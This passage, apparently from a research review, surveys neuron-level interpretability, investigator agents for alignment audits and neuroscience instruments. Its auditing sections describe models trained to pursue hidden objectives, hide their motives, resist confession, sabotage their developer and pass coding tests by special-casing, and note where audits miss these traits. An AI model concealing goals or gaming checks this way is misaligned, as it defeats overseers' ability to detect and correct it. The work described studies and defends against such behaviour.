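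The group then tested 23 open models, from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In every family of ordinary models, the larger ones needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number of neurons per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, which is too many for anyone to read. Arora's circuits are much smaller because they explain a single behavior, whereas these neurons account for everything the model does at that token.

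inneratom-ai also raises doubts about measuring neurons inside experts. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. Simply clustering the same tokens made neurons look almost as selective. The group hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends less on the token, so the objection may not apply there.

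### Testing the descriptions

To find out what a neuron does, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons caused each important activation and which later neurons used it. They then clustered these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. But some neurons were truly polysemantic.

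AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote short descriptions, which the researchers tested in several ways:

- Given the description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The comparison was with random text, which makes the task fairly easy. A Colorado neuron's description would face a harder test on passages about Utah.
- A model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token, and the researchers put these predictions in place of the real ones. This undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that the test could restore.
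- An agent used the description to write new text, which made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation is a better test than the 2023 one because it scores descriptions on how well they predict activations that affect what the model does. The synthetic texts also show that the descriptions can predict behavior outside the data used to produce them.

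testingthewaters objects that results like these depend on the dataset. One of the original reasons for interpretability was to anticipate harmful behavior in situations nobody has seen. A description based on ordinary text may miss a function that the neuron has only in rare situations, and the synthetic texts wouldn't reveal it, because the agent writes them to fit the description it already has. Finding such functions would require searching for inputs that activate the neuron but contradict its description.

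*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports mixed first reactions to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda said it was interesting but no significant update to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Cammarata replied that his findings weren't a complete solution and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. The experiments that came out in November partly answer Potts's objection but not Hilton's, because describing every neuron would still fall far short of explaining how billions of connections produce an answer.

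Goodfire also has money at stake, which is a good reason to give extra weight to studies from elsewhere. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's chief executive had earlier promoted SAEs as a breakthrough in resolving superposition, according to a summary of Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*.

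### What a neuron adds

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellows program, studied how neurons affect the model's output, whereas most earlier work had looked at what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires both for the Gospel writer John and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Its inputs make it look polysemantic, but in both cases it pushes the model toward the word "John". An automated description of the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention the name.

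Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to read what neurons add. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This does not imply that 99% of neurons have one meaning, because a neuron could still add different things at its two poles.

They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This is surprising because research using crosscoders had found that most features' directions change substantially between layers. The two results may be compatible if later layers can still use vectors in the form that earlier layers produce. Facts were spread over many neurons, as earlier research had suggested. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of them represented concepts related to the fact.

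In the second half of the project, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried neurons on practical tasks. They selected neurons using each neuron's description, lens readout and the passages that activated it most. No step required training or labeled examples.

- For detecting harmful text, the neurons generally beat searches for keywords or similar text, but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.
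- For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods.
- For auditing, they helped find hidden behaviors in finetuned models, including backdoors and traits that a model had picked up from another model's seemingly unrelated output.
- In models that were supposed to have unlearned dangerous knowledge about hacking, neurons helped show that most methods had apparently hidden the knowledge instead of removing it.

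The audits show a practical advantage of neurons over dictionaries. Finetuning changes a network's weights but not its set of neurons, so researchers can compare each neuron before and after finetuning. A crosscoder has to learn which features correspond, and sometimes matches them incorrectly. For detection, though, a linear probe is still the better choice when labels are available, as it was with SAEs.

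### Interference that remains

Even if neurons are readable, they connect through a shared residual stream. The stream in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers per token, so at most 4,096 of the model's neurons can write in directions that are all at right angles. As with transcoder features, the direct connection between two neurons depends on how well the direction the earlier one writes matches the direction the later one reads. For random directions of length 1, the dot product is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, positive or negative. Researchers call these accidental connections interference weights. Each one is small, but if 400 unrelated neurons are active at the same strength, their combined effect is typically √400 × 0.016, or about 0.31, which could hide a real connection of 0.3. A circuit drawn from the weights alone would therefore contain many meaningless links. Attribution methods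 ignore neurons that aren't active on the prompt, which removes most of these links, but not the ones between active neurons.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this division, with concepts overlapping in the residual stream but not in the neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise, that correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile, and that compression is much more necessary in the stream. She also points out that a Goodfire method for splitting up a model's weights found fewer active MLP components than there are neurons. If neurons held many overlapping computations, one would expect more components than neurons.

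Neurons aren't the best units for explaining every network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons explained AlexNet, an early image classifier, less completely and less understandably than principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. This doesn't refute Cammarata's view of newer models, because AlexNet predates the architectural improvements he credits and principal components differ from SAE features.

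### What survived the detour

The researchers who returned to neurons brought many newer tools and resources with them:

| Tool or resource | Where it came from | Who used it on neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | LRP for image models | Arora and colleagues |
| Verb-agreement benchmark and code | research on circuits of SAE features | Arora and colleagues |
| The Dallas circuit, as a known answer | attribution graphs | Arora and colleagues |
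| Jacobian lens | the logit lens | Shone and Dunlap |
| Automated neuron descriptions | OpenAI's 2023 project and its successors | Shone and Dunlap |
| Agents that run experiments | better language models | Tigges and colleagues |

Research on dictionaries contributed a benchmark, code and a worked example, but the dictionaries themselves were used only for comparison. The tools that made neurons easier to read mostly came from other lines of work. Neuron research might therefore have recovered without SAEs, though perhaps later, since the SAE work set a standard that neurons had to meet.

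Artifact reuse, one of the four tests, is strong. Arora and colleagues built directly on existing code, and Shone and Dunlap used the kind of automated descriptions that Choi and colleagues produced in 2024. Design inheritance is also strong, but it comes more from attribution methods and lenses than from SAEs. The record on lessons is poor in places. Cammarata and his co-authors described recursive generalization in a subsection of a 2021 paper, which he says people forgot, and comparisons with dictionaries kept using the weaker MLP baseline. Circuit tracing shows a clear capability gain, because the circuits shrank while the model and benchmark stayed the same. On safety tasks, the gain so far is mainly in convenience.

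Researchers had largely stopped using individual neurons, and relevance patching and the Jacobian lens helped bring them back. This also complicates the earlier calculation about tools falling out of use, which treated every loss as permanent. Neurons may keep becoming more useful without any further work on neurons themselves. For example, Anthropic's J++ lens could make the same neurons easier to interpret.

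## Investigator agents that combine several tools

The AI agents that ran experiments on neurons described one neuron at a time. An investigator agent tries to find out how a whole model behaves and why. It can find a lead with one tool and check it with another, so if interpretability tools help one another anywhere, they should do so here.

### Guess, test, revise

An investigator agent is a language model connected to a program that runs tools for it. The agent forms a hypothesis and requests a tool, and the program returns the result. The agent then revises its hypothesis and tries something else, repeating this until it is confident or reaches a limit.

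MAIA, which Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an early agent of this kind. The survey *Explainable and Interpretable Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) describes its purpose as interpreting features and discovering how models fail. *AnyBottle* (2026) still uses a version of MAIA to label visual concepts. Following its instructions, the agent writes short programs that fetch the photos that activate a unit most, generate or edit images, and measure the unit's response. Suppose the top photos all show dogs on grass. The agent could generate images of a dog on sand and of an empty lawn. If only the dog activates the unit, the agent drops grass from its hypothesis and might try other animals next. The instructions recommend one to three prompts or edits per experiment, and the agent has to conclude after 25 rounds.

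*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) adapted MAIA's interface for a new agent, SAIA, which can reuse variables from its earlier experiments. SAIA can also run on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while MAIA's original code used an older GPT-4 model. Any improvement over MAIA could therefore come from the interface or the model.

Letting an agent run experiments doesn't guarantee better explanations. In *Automating Interpretability with Agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne tried to improve on Delphi, an automatic pipeline whose explanations of features failed 38% of the time. Their agent could form hypotheses and run causal tests, but its explanations scored 82%, compared with 84% for Delphi's. Human experts, who could test prompts and steer the model, scored 58%. Parkhamchuk and Payne take this as weak evidence of a ceiling on what the scores can measure.

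### An auditing game with a planted motive

Researchers rarely know what an audit of a real model should find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues therefore trained a model organism to have a secret objective and asked four human teams to find it.

The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training text included synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which claimed that reward models (models that score answers during training) share 52 unusual preferences. For example, they supposedly like chocolate in recipes and dislike advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. To win, the auditor has to discover the motive behind all the quirks, which is that the target does whatever it believes reward models will score highly.

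*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) reports that three of the four teams in an earlier auditing game found the objective. The training data was crucial to their success. Anthropic explains that interpretability tools worked by helping auditors trace the odd behavior back to the data that caused it.

This route makes the game easier than many real audits would be, because the fake documents nearly state the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave an agent a search tool for the pretraining text alone, it often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Similarly, earlier agents could win with an SAE trained on the target's own data, but failed with one whose training data left out the fake documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that an SAE trained on the target's data is mainly a complicated way of searching for incriminating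 text.

Developers can search their own training data, so these wins have some value. But harmful data may be extremely rare, and a model's misalignment may not come from any particular documents.

### Anthropic's auditing agents

People can play this auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An agent starts fresh every time, so researchers can run many audits both with and without a given tool. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, from July 2025, describes an investigator agent that can chat with the target, search its training data and examine its activations.

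The investigator solved the game 13% of the time under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses, so Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and had an outer loop combine their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Repetition alone could produce a gain of this size. Four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would succeed at least once 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴), although the system would still have to recognize the right answer.

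Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and searching the training data by meaning were both key to winning the game. Because it developed and tested the agent on the same game, the success rates may be unrepresentative. A separate agent that relied on conversation alone, holding hundreds of conversations in parallel, found 7 of 10 behaviors that researchers had planted in other test models, though a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

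People and agents can also work together. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had one person and an auditing agent examine five models. The pair identified all three that had learned to sabotage Anthropic and didn't flag the two harmless ones. The three models hadn't been trained to hide their behavior, so finding them was easier than finding a concealed motive.

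### AuditBench

Testing a tool on one model can't show whether it works in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as opposing AI regulation or inventing citations. They taught each behavior with either example conversations or documents describing it. They also trained the models not to confess, using a weaker and a stronger method. The weaker method trains the model on answers with the confession removed, and the stronger one also penalizes the original confession.

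The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It kept a research log and a list of candidate behaviors, and after writing 25,000 tokens it had to submit up to ten guesses. A language model judged whether any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 audits per target for each of 13 sets of tools. One set allowed only ordinary chat, and each of the other 12 added one tool to chat.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Hidden behavior found |
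|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without generated prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, the agent chooses the first words of the target's answer. None of these techniques uses the target's internals. In the three best setups, an extra language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and ran them all.

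The five tools that used the target's internals were SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering vector. Their effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target. With the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that learned from documents, but the rate stayed around 34% on models that learned from conversations. With the stronger training, the success rate was lower than with chat alone, by 3.5 percentage points for document-trained models and 3.8 for conversation-trained models.

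Internal tools made a large difference in some audits. On one target that opposed AI regulation, the agent found the behavior in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAEs, whose features pointed to AI governance. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 runs each with prefilling and text completion using generated prompts.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AuditBench* called the results "a meaningful negative update" on this kind of interpretability for auditing. The researchers had trained the targets to resist questioning, so internal tools should have had an advantage, but they mostly failed to beat conversation. Another commenter agreed about current methods but thought much better ones might exist. The second view seems fairer, since two of the five tools were an SAE and the logit lens, which dates from 2020, and neither helped much. The targets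 are also artificial. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow finetuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model, which may make the behavior easier to find than one that arises naturally.

### Why good tools don't always help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an agent, by checking whether its output contained evidence of the hidden behavior. Tools that did well in these tests often failed to improve the agent's success rate, for three main reasons.

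Agents often underused their tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, they never tried it. When they could choose the first words of the target's answer, they often chose words it would probably have produced anyway.

Tools also distracted the agents. Agents that read Petri's reports questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of these agents used their questions to follow up Petri's ideas, such as self-preservation, which was not one of the planted behaviors. Models steered toward honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, which sent the agents after false leads.

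Agents sometimes failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One target model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the specific tests. SAE features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, Petri's reports described a model becoming increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, which the agents mistook for sycophancy.

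User sampling, in which the target writes the user's messages, is an example of a tool used well. One target gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Chat rarely exposed this, and none of the internal tools helped. With user sampling, the target invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the target treated people from different AI companies, and found the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the targets with weaker training against confession.

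### Agents with natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the Oxford game in May 2026 with natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in ordinary text. To avoid the earlier problem with SAEs, they trained both the autoencoder and a new SAE on generic text without the fake documents. But the autoencoder started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained some knowledge of those documents. This is fair, because a developer auditing its own model could do the same.

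The investigator was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it didn't know about the original game. Without access to the training data, agents won between 12% and 15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe and used the autoencoder to examine the answer. The feature descriptions labeled the behavior as a known bias of reward models. The researchers found sparse autoencoder features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the motive behind them.

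The result has some weaknesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the 2025 grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, because the old rules had undervalued it. The change seems reasonable, but it favors the kind of evidence their tool produces. The output of an autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned specific quirks but not reward models, so success also depended on choosing the right layer. The tool didn't significantly increase the number of quirks the agents found.

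More access could also make agents perform worse. Agents that could search only the pretraining text did better than agents that could search all the training data, because the second group expected the problem to come from the later stages of training and mostly looked there. The autoencoder helped agents with all the data but not those with only the pretraining text, for which it was almost a distraction from searching.

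### A test for combination

An agent with several tools may do well only because one of them is good. To find out whether two tools work well together, researchers can compare the joint result with what independent tools would achieve. If tool A finds a share a of the planted traits and tool B finds a share b, then:

expected joint result = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

Suppose A finds 40% and B finds 30%. Independent tools would together miss 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, and find 58%.

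| Joint result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Below 40% | the tools get in each other's way |
| 40% to 58% | they find many of the same traits |
| 58% to 70% | they find different traits or help each other |
| Above 70% | they help each other |

The last boundary is 70% because two tools that find 40% and 30% of the traits on their own can reach 70% together if they never find the same trait. Above 70%, the combination must be finding some traits that neither tool finds alone.

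The calculation needs two corrections. The first is for difficulty, since some traits are easy for every tool to find. Suppose half the traits are easy, and A finds 70% of these and B finds 50%, while each finds 10% of the hard ones. The averages are still 40% and 30%, but independent tools would together find 85% of the easy traits and 19% of the hard ones, or 52% overall. A joint result of 50%, which looked like clear overlap before this correction, is close to what independent tools would find.

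The comparison also needs to be corrected for effort. Agents behave differently from run to run, so a second attempt with the same tool also finds more traits. If tool A has a 40% chance of finding each trait on each attempt, two attempts find 64% of the traits on average, which is better than one attempt with each tool. A fair test therefore gives the combination and each single tool the same budget.

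AuditBench can't show whether tools such as SAEs and activation oracles help each other, because no agent had both. It does show that some tools interfere with chat. Adding either Petri's reports or honesty steering lowered the success rate below the 35.5% for chat alone, even though the agent could have ignored the reports and, with honesty steering, still saw the target's normal answers.

Two behaviors allow a rough version of the full test. With chat alone, the agent found excessive deference to users in 17 of 64 runs and a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64. With Petri's reports, it found them in 41 and 37 runs. If separate runs are independent, pooling the guesses from two runs would give:

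| Runs | Deference | Animal welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One with chat | 27% | 94% | 60% |
| One with chat and Petri | 64% | 58% | 61% |
| Two with chat | 46% | almost 100% | 73% |
| Two with chat and Petri | 87% | 82% | 85% |
| One of each | 74% | 97% | 85% |

Combining the two setups has no advantage at equal effort. One run with chat and one with Petri do better than two runs with chat, but on average only as well as two runs with Petri. These behaviors are striking examples, not a representative sample, and the calculation ignores differences between targets. It still shows that the benefit of extra attempts could easily be mistaken for a benefit of combining tools.

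Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came closer to a real test because they varied which tools their agents had. The autoencoder improved results for agents that could already search all the training data, so it contributed something that searching missed. But this doesn't show that the two tools did better together than independent tools would have.

### Better tools or better agents?

Agents also improve because the language models behind them improve. To separate the two effects, researchers can test an older and a newer agent, each with and without the tool. With invented numbers:

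| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Older agent | 20% | 25% |
| Newer agent | 40% | 55% |

The last result is 35 points higher than the first. Switching to the newer agent accounts for 20 of those points, and the tool added 5 points for the older agent. The remaining 10 come from the newer agent making better use of the tool.

Results from different years can't be compared directly. Anthropic's investigator won 13% of the time in 2025 and agents with the autoencoder won 12% to 15% in 2026, but the later agents had no access to the training data and used a different language model and different software. Comparisons within each study are more reliable. The autoencoder study always used Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator, so a better agent can't explain the rise from under 3%.

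AuditBench also kept its investigator fixed, so its gains came from the tools, but the largest gains came from generating many more prompts. The 25,000-token limit didn't count tool output, so those agents had much more material to work with. Sheshadri and colleagues think how a tool is packaged may matter less as agents become more capable. Running the same benchmark with a stronger investigator would test this.

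### What the agents inherited

Work on investigator agents reuses earlier artifacts heavily. AuditBench's agent used Goodfire's published SAEs for Llama, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused the target model from the original auditing game. Some agents also clearly build on earlier designs, as SAIA does on MAIA and Anthropic's 2026 investigator does on its 2025 one. But AuditBench doesn't cite MAIA, and its investigator runs on Anthropic's general-purpose software for agents, so auditing researchers may have got the basic loop from that software rather than from MAIA.

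Researchers also learned from earlier failures. The autoencoder study used generic training text in direct response to criticism of SAEs as a search tool. Like the original game, AuditBench trained its targets not to confess, and it varied the training methods because some make models unusually easy to audit. Its developers checked over 11,000 audit transcripts for behaviors that nobody had planted. They found that a data error had taught some targets to write fake replies from the user, so they retrained those models and repeated the experiments.

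In the autoencoder study, adding one new tool produced a capability gain with the target and agent held fixed, though the grading was adjusted. Nobody has yet shown that several interpretability tools achieve more together than they would independently.

Agents might also contribute to compounding by making new tools quicker to test. Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 of their targets for developing tools and used quick automatic checks to compare versions before running expensive audits. They used these checks to choose filters for the SAE output, set the strength of their steering vectors, and rule out persona vectors, which did worse than other kinds of steering. Other groups can now do the same with the published models and agent. However, the benchmark would speed up work on prompting tools just as much, and those tools currently do best on it.

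## Recording and perturbation methods in neuroscience

Investigator agents and most of the tools they use are only a few years old. Neuroscientists have been recording from and perturbing nervous systems for far longer, so their instruments show how tools can build on one another over decades. Interpretability also shares some methods with neuroscience. Sparse autoencoders grew out of a model of vision, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes linear probes as essentially equivalent to multi-voxel pattern analysis, an established way of reading information from brain scans.

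### From whole nerve fibers to single channels

A nerve impulse is a brief swing in the voltage across a cell's membrane, caused by ions (charged atoms) flowing through it. In the 1940s this was hard to study, because the voltage determines how easily ions cross and the ions that cross change the voltage. The voltage clamp solves the problem with a feedback circuit that holds the voltage constant and measures the current needed to do so. The total current is:

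membrane current = C × dV/dt + g_Na (V − E_Na) + g_K (V − E_K) + a small leak

Here V is the voltage, C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and g is how easily sodium (Na) or potassium (K) ions cross. E is the voltage at which the net flow of that ion would stop. When the clamp holds V constant, dV/dt is zero, so the first term disappears. After separating the sodium and potassium currents, researchers can calculate each g.

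George Marmont began developing the method in Kenneth Cole's laboratory just after the Second World War. When Alan Hodgkin visited in 1948, he noticed that the current always started late, which didn't fit earlier simulations by his colleague Andrew Huxley. The mismatch led the two to suspect slow electronics, according to *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels*, so a model had helped expose a flaw in an instrument. In 1952 they published their own measurements from the squid's giant nerve fiber, with equations for how each conductance g changes with voltage and time. These measurements led to a better model, which *The 70‐year search for the voltage‐sensing mechanism of ion channels* says accurately described the impulse's time course, its threshold and how it travels.

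Hodgkin and Huxley's equations made no assumptions about what the membrane contains. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* points out that none of the 1952 papers mentions ion channels, the protein pores that ions pass through. The lack of assumptions probably helped the equations remain useful after the channels were discovered. Researchers still use them to model membranes, as *From squid giant axon to automated patch-clamp* notes.

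By the early 1970s there was good indirect evidence for channels, but nobody had recorded the current through a single one in a living cell. Catacuzzeno and Franciolini (2025), in *Celebrating 50 Years of Single-Channel Recording with the Patch Clamp*, describe how Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann did it. Other researchers had estimated from fluctuations in larger currents that one channel has a conductance of about 20 picosiemens. At 120 millivolts, that gives 2.4 picoamps (trillionths of an amp), so Neher and Sakmann knew roughly how small a signal they were looking for. They pressed a glass pipette with a tip a few micrometers wide against a frog muscle fiber, to isolate a patch of membrane with only a few channels. Ions leaking between the glass and the membrane caused noise:

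noise = √(4kTf / R)

R is the resistance of the seal, f the range of frequencies recorded, T the temperature and k Boltzmann's constant. With f at 1,000 hertz and a seal of 100 megaohms, the noise is 0.4 picoamps, and other parts of the apparatus add more. This was just low enough for the first single-channel recordings, which Neher and Sakmann published in 1976. The new tool depended directly on an older one, the conventional voltage clamp, which controlled the fiber's voltage during the experiment. Sakmann had also learned in Bernard Katz's laboratory in London how to clean the muscle with enzymes.

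Neher and Sakmann then spent years trying to improve the seal by cleaning cells and changing the glass. In their account, quoted in *Circuits and Synapses*, they had almost given up by about 1980, when they "noticed by chance" that slight suction made the seal over a hundred times tighter. In one recording, the resistance jumped from 150 megaohms to 60,000. A seal of 10,000 megaohms reduces the noise to 0.04 picoamps, a tenth of the earlier level. It also lets the pipette control the patch's voltage without the extra electrodes needed before. This is a clear capability gain on a fixed task, but good tools and a well-defined target had not been enough to produce it. Researchers still don't fully understand why the seal forms.

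The patch clamp remains the gold standard for studying currents through ion channels, according to *Electrophysiological evaluation of the effect of peptide toxins on voltage-gated ion channels*. Researchers have extended it to structures inside cells, such as mitochondria, as *Ion channel and biophysical properties of extracellular vesicles* reports.

### Recording from many neurons

A patch pipette records from one cell at a time, but a microscope can follow many neurons at once using calcium indicators, proteins that glow more brightly when a neuron fires and calcium enters it. Researchers have repeatedly re-engineered one family of these indicators, GCaMP. In 2023, *Fast and sensitive GCaMP calcium indicators for imaging neural populations* introduced jGCaMP8, which reaches half its peak brightness in only 2 milliseconds. Its developers made it by adding targeted mutations to GCaMP6.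 Other researchers then adapted it for worms, as *Adapting and optimizing GCaMP8f for use in Caenorhabditis elegans* describes.

*Precise calcium-to-spike inference using biophysical generative models* compared the fast versions of generations 6, 7 and 8 in the same type of cell. The newest had the fastest response, the largest change in brightness per impulse and the clearest signal. But Dynes, Yeromin and Cahalan (2023), in *Photoswitching alters fluorescence readout of jGCaMP8 Ca2+ indicators tethered to Orai1 channels*, checked jGCaMP8 with electrical recordings, an older method, and found that its brightness could fall rapidly while the calcium level stayed the same. Someone using only the microscope might have thought calcium was falling. The electrical recordings also helped the researchers find a mutant without this problem.

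Neuropixels probes are thin silicon needles that record impulses electrically at many points along their length. Earlier silicon probes and wire bundles typically had 4 to 64 recording sites.

| Probe | Recording sites | Sites recorded at once |
|---|---|---|
| Neuropixels 1.0 | 960 | 384 |
| Neuropixels 2.0, with four shanks | 5,120 | 384 |
| Neuropixels 2.0 Quad Base | 5,120 | 1,536 |

*Multiregion neuronal activity* credits the first version's cleaner signal to amplifiers built into the probe, which manufacturers make with the same technology as computer chips. *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication* (Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest version, which keeps the shanks and sites of version 2.0 but has a larger base with four times the electronics. Two of these probes recorded an average of 1,139 neurons per session in mice. Using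 only as many channels as standard probes have, the researchers recorded 285.

Some results also require simultaneous recording. Two Quad Base probes have eight shanks, which form 28 pairs. Four successive two-shank recordings use the same total number of channels but cover only four pairs. As a result, a single session with the new probes yielded more statistical links between neurons than four simulated sessions with the old ones. Artifact reuse can be physical, as in *An adaptable, reusable, and light implant for chronic Neuropixels probes*, where the same probe implants worked in up to six animals.

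### Controlling neurons with light

Recording can't show what a group of neurons contributes to behavior, so researchers also need ways to switch neurons on and off. In 2005, Edward Boyden, Karl Deisseroth and colleagues gave neurons the gene for an ion channel that opens in blue light. The channel came from research on how algae respond to light, but the team relied on a recording tool, the patch clamp, to show that brief flashes triggered impulses at precise times. This work started optogenetics, which can target one type of cell, whereas an electrode stimulates whatever cells are nearby.

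Combining recording with optogenetics can answer questions that neither method could answer alone. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2016 study of mice that had to plan a movement and then wait. Activity in the motor cortex on both sides of the brain predicted the coming movement. Each side might have maintained this activity independently, or the two might have depended on each other. The researchers used light to silence one side briefly while they recorded from it. When they stopped, the activity quickly returned to its previous pattern. When they silenced both sides, it didn't recover before the wait was over. This suggests that either side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Recording alone would have shown only that both sides were active, and silencing without recording would have missed the recovery.

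Patch-seq is another true combination of methods. Researchers record from a neuron through a patch pipette, draw out some of its contents with the same pipette and sequence the RNA. They can then match a cell's electrical behavior to the genes it uses, which they couldn't do if they recorded from some cells and sequenced others.

Some interpretability experiments, such as Lindsey and colleagues' test of the Dallas graph, combine recording and perturbation as the mouse experiment did. In both fields, the effect of a perturbation can be a misleading measure of how much the perturbed part contributes. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing a brain region disrupts singing at once, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden change also disturbs regions downstream, so it exaggerates what the silenced region does. Hu and colleagues point out that when researchers ablate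 attention heads in a language model, later parts of the model can partly compensate, which can make the heads look less important than they are.

| Instrument | What earlier tools supplied | What happened to the earlier tools |
|---|---|---|
| Patch clamp | voltage control and an estimate of the signal's size | the voltage clamp became part of the new method |
| jGCaMP8 | most of the protein's design, from GCaMP6 | electrical recording remains the check on calcium indicators |
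| Optogenetics | patch-clamp recordings to prove that it worked | electrical recording and stimulation both remain in use |
| Quad Base | shanks and recording sites, from Neuropixels 2.0 | standard Neuropixels probes remain in wide use |

These instruments pass all four tests, and old tools rarely disappeared. It is less clear whether they compounded. The patch clamp came 24 years after the Hodgkin–Huxley papers, and some later progress depended on chip manufacturing and genetic engineering, much as investigator agents depend on better language models.

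### False positives in brain imaging

Good instruments can still produce false findings. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) estimates brain activity from changes in blood oxygen. It divides the brain into tens of thousands of small blocks, called voxels, and researchers often run a separate statistical test on each one, so some voxels will seem active by chance.

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned a dead salmon to show how testing many voxels without correction can produce false positives. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, they showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. Out of 8,064 voxels, 16 were significantly more active during the photographs than during rest. At the cutoff of p < 0.001, about eight would be expected by chance. Image processing also blurs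 neighboring voxels together, so false positives clump together and can look like an active region. The simplest correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests, which here would give a cutoff of about 0.000006. The team used two less strict corrections, and no voxels remained significant under either.

Every major fMRI software package already included such corrections, but many researchers took years to apply them. In the journal article that followed the salmon poster, Bennett and colleagues checked studies from 2008 in five journals and found that only 60% to 75% had used one.

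Even studies that corrected for multiple comparisons could have too many false positives. In cluster inference, researchers first keep every voxel above some cutoff and then ask whether any group of neighboring voxels is larger than chance would produce. *Cluster failure* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2016) tested this method on resting scans of healthy people, analyzed as if the people had been doing tasks. Only 5% of the 3 million random group analyses should have found anything, but with the most common software the figure could reach 70%. The software assumed that the similarity between voxels drops off quickly with distance, in a bell-shaped curve, but in real scans it extends much farther. A permutation test, which estimates chance by reshuffling the data, largely avoided the problem.

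The significance statement of *Cluster failure* originally said that the results called some 40,000 studies into question, which was roughly the entire fMRI literature (quoted on Andrew Gelman's blog in *fMRI clusterf*, 2016). Nichols soon wrote on the NISOx blog that he regretted the number (*Errata for Cluster failure*, 2016). He estimated that about 3,500 papers had combined cluster inference with a cutoff loose enough to cause severe problems, and that another 13,000 seemed to have used no correction for multiple comparisons. The journal at first refused to print a correction, but later published one that changed "some 40,000" to "a number of".

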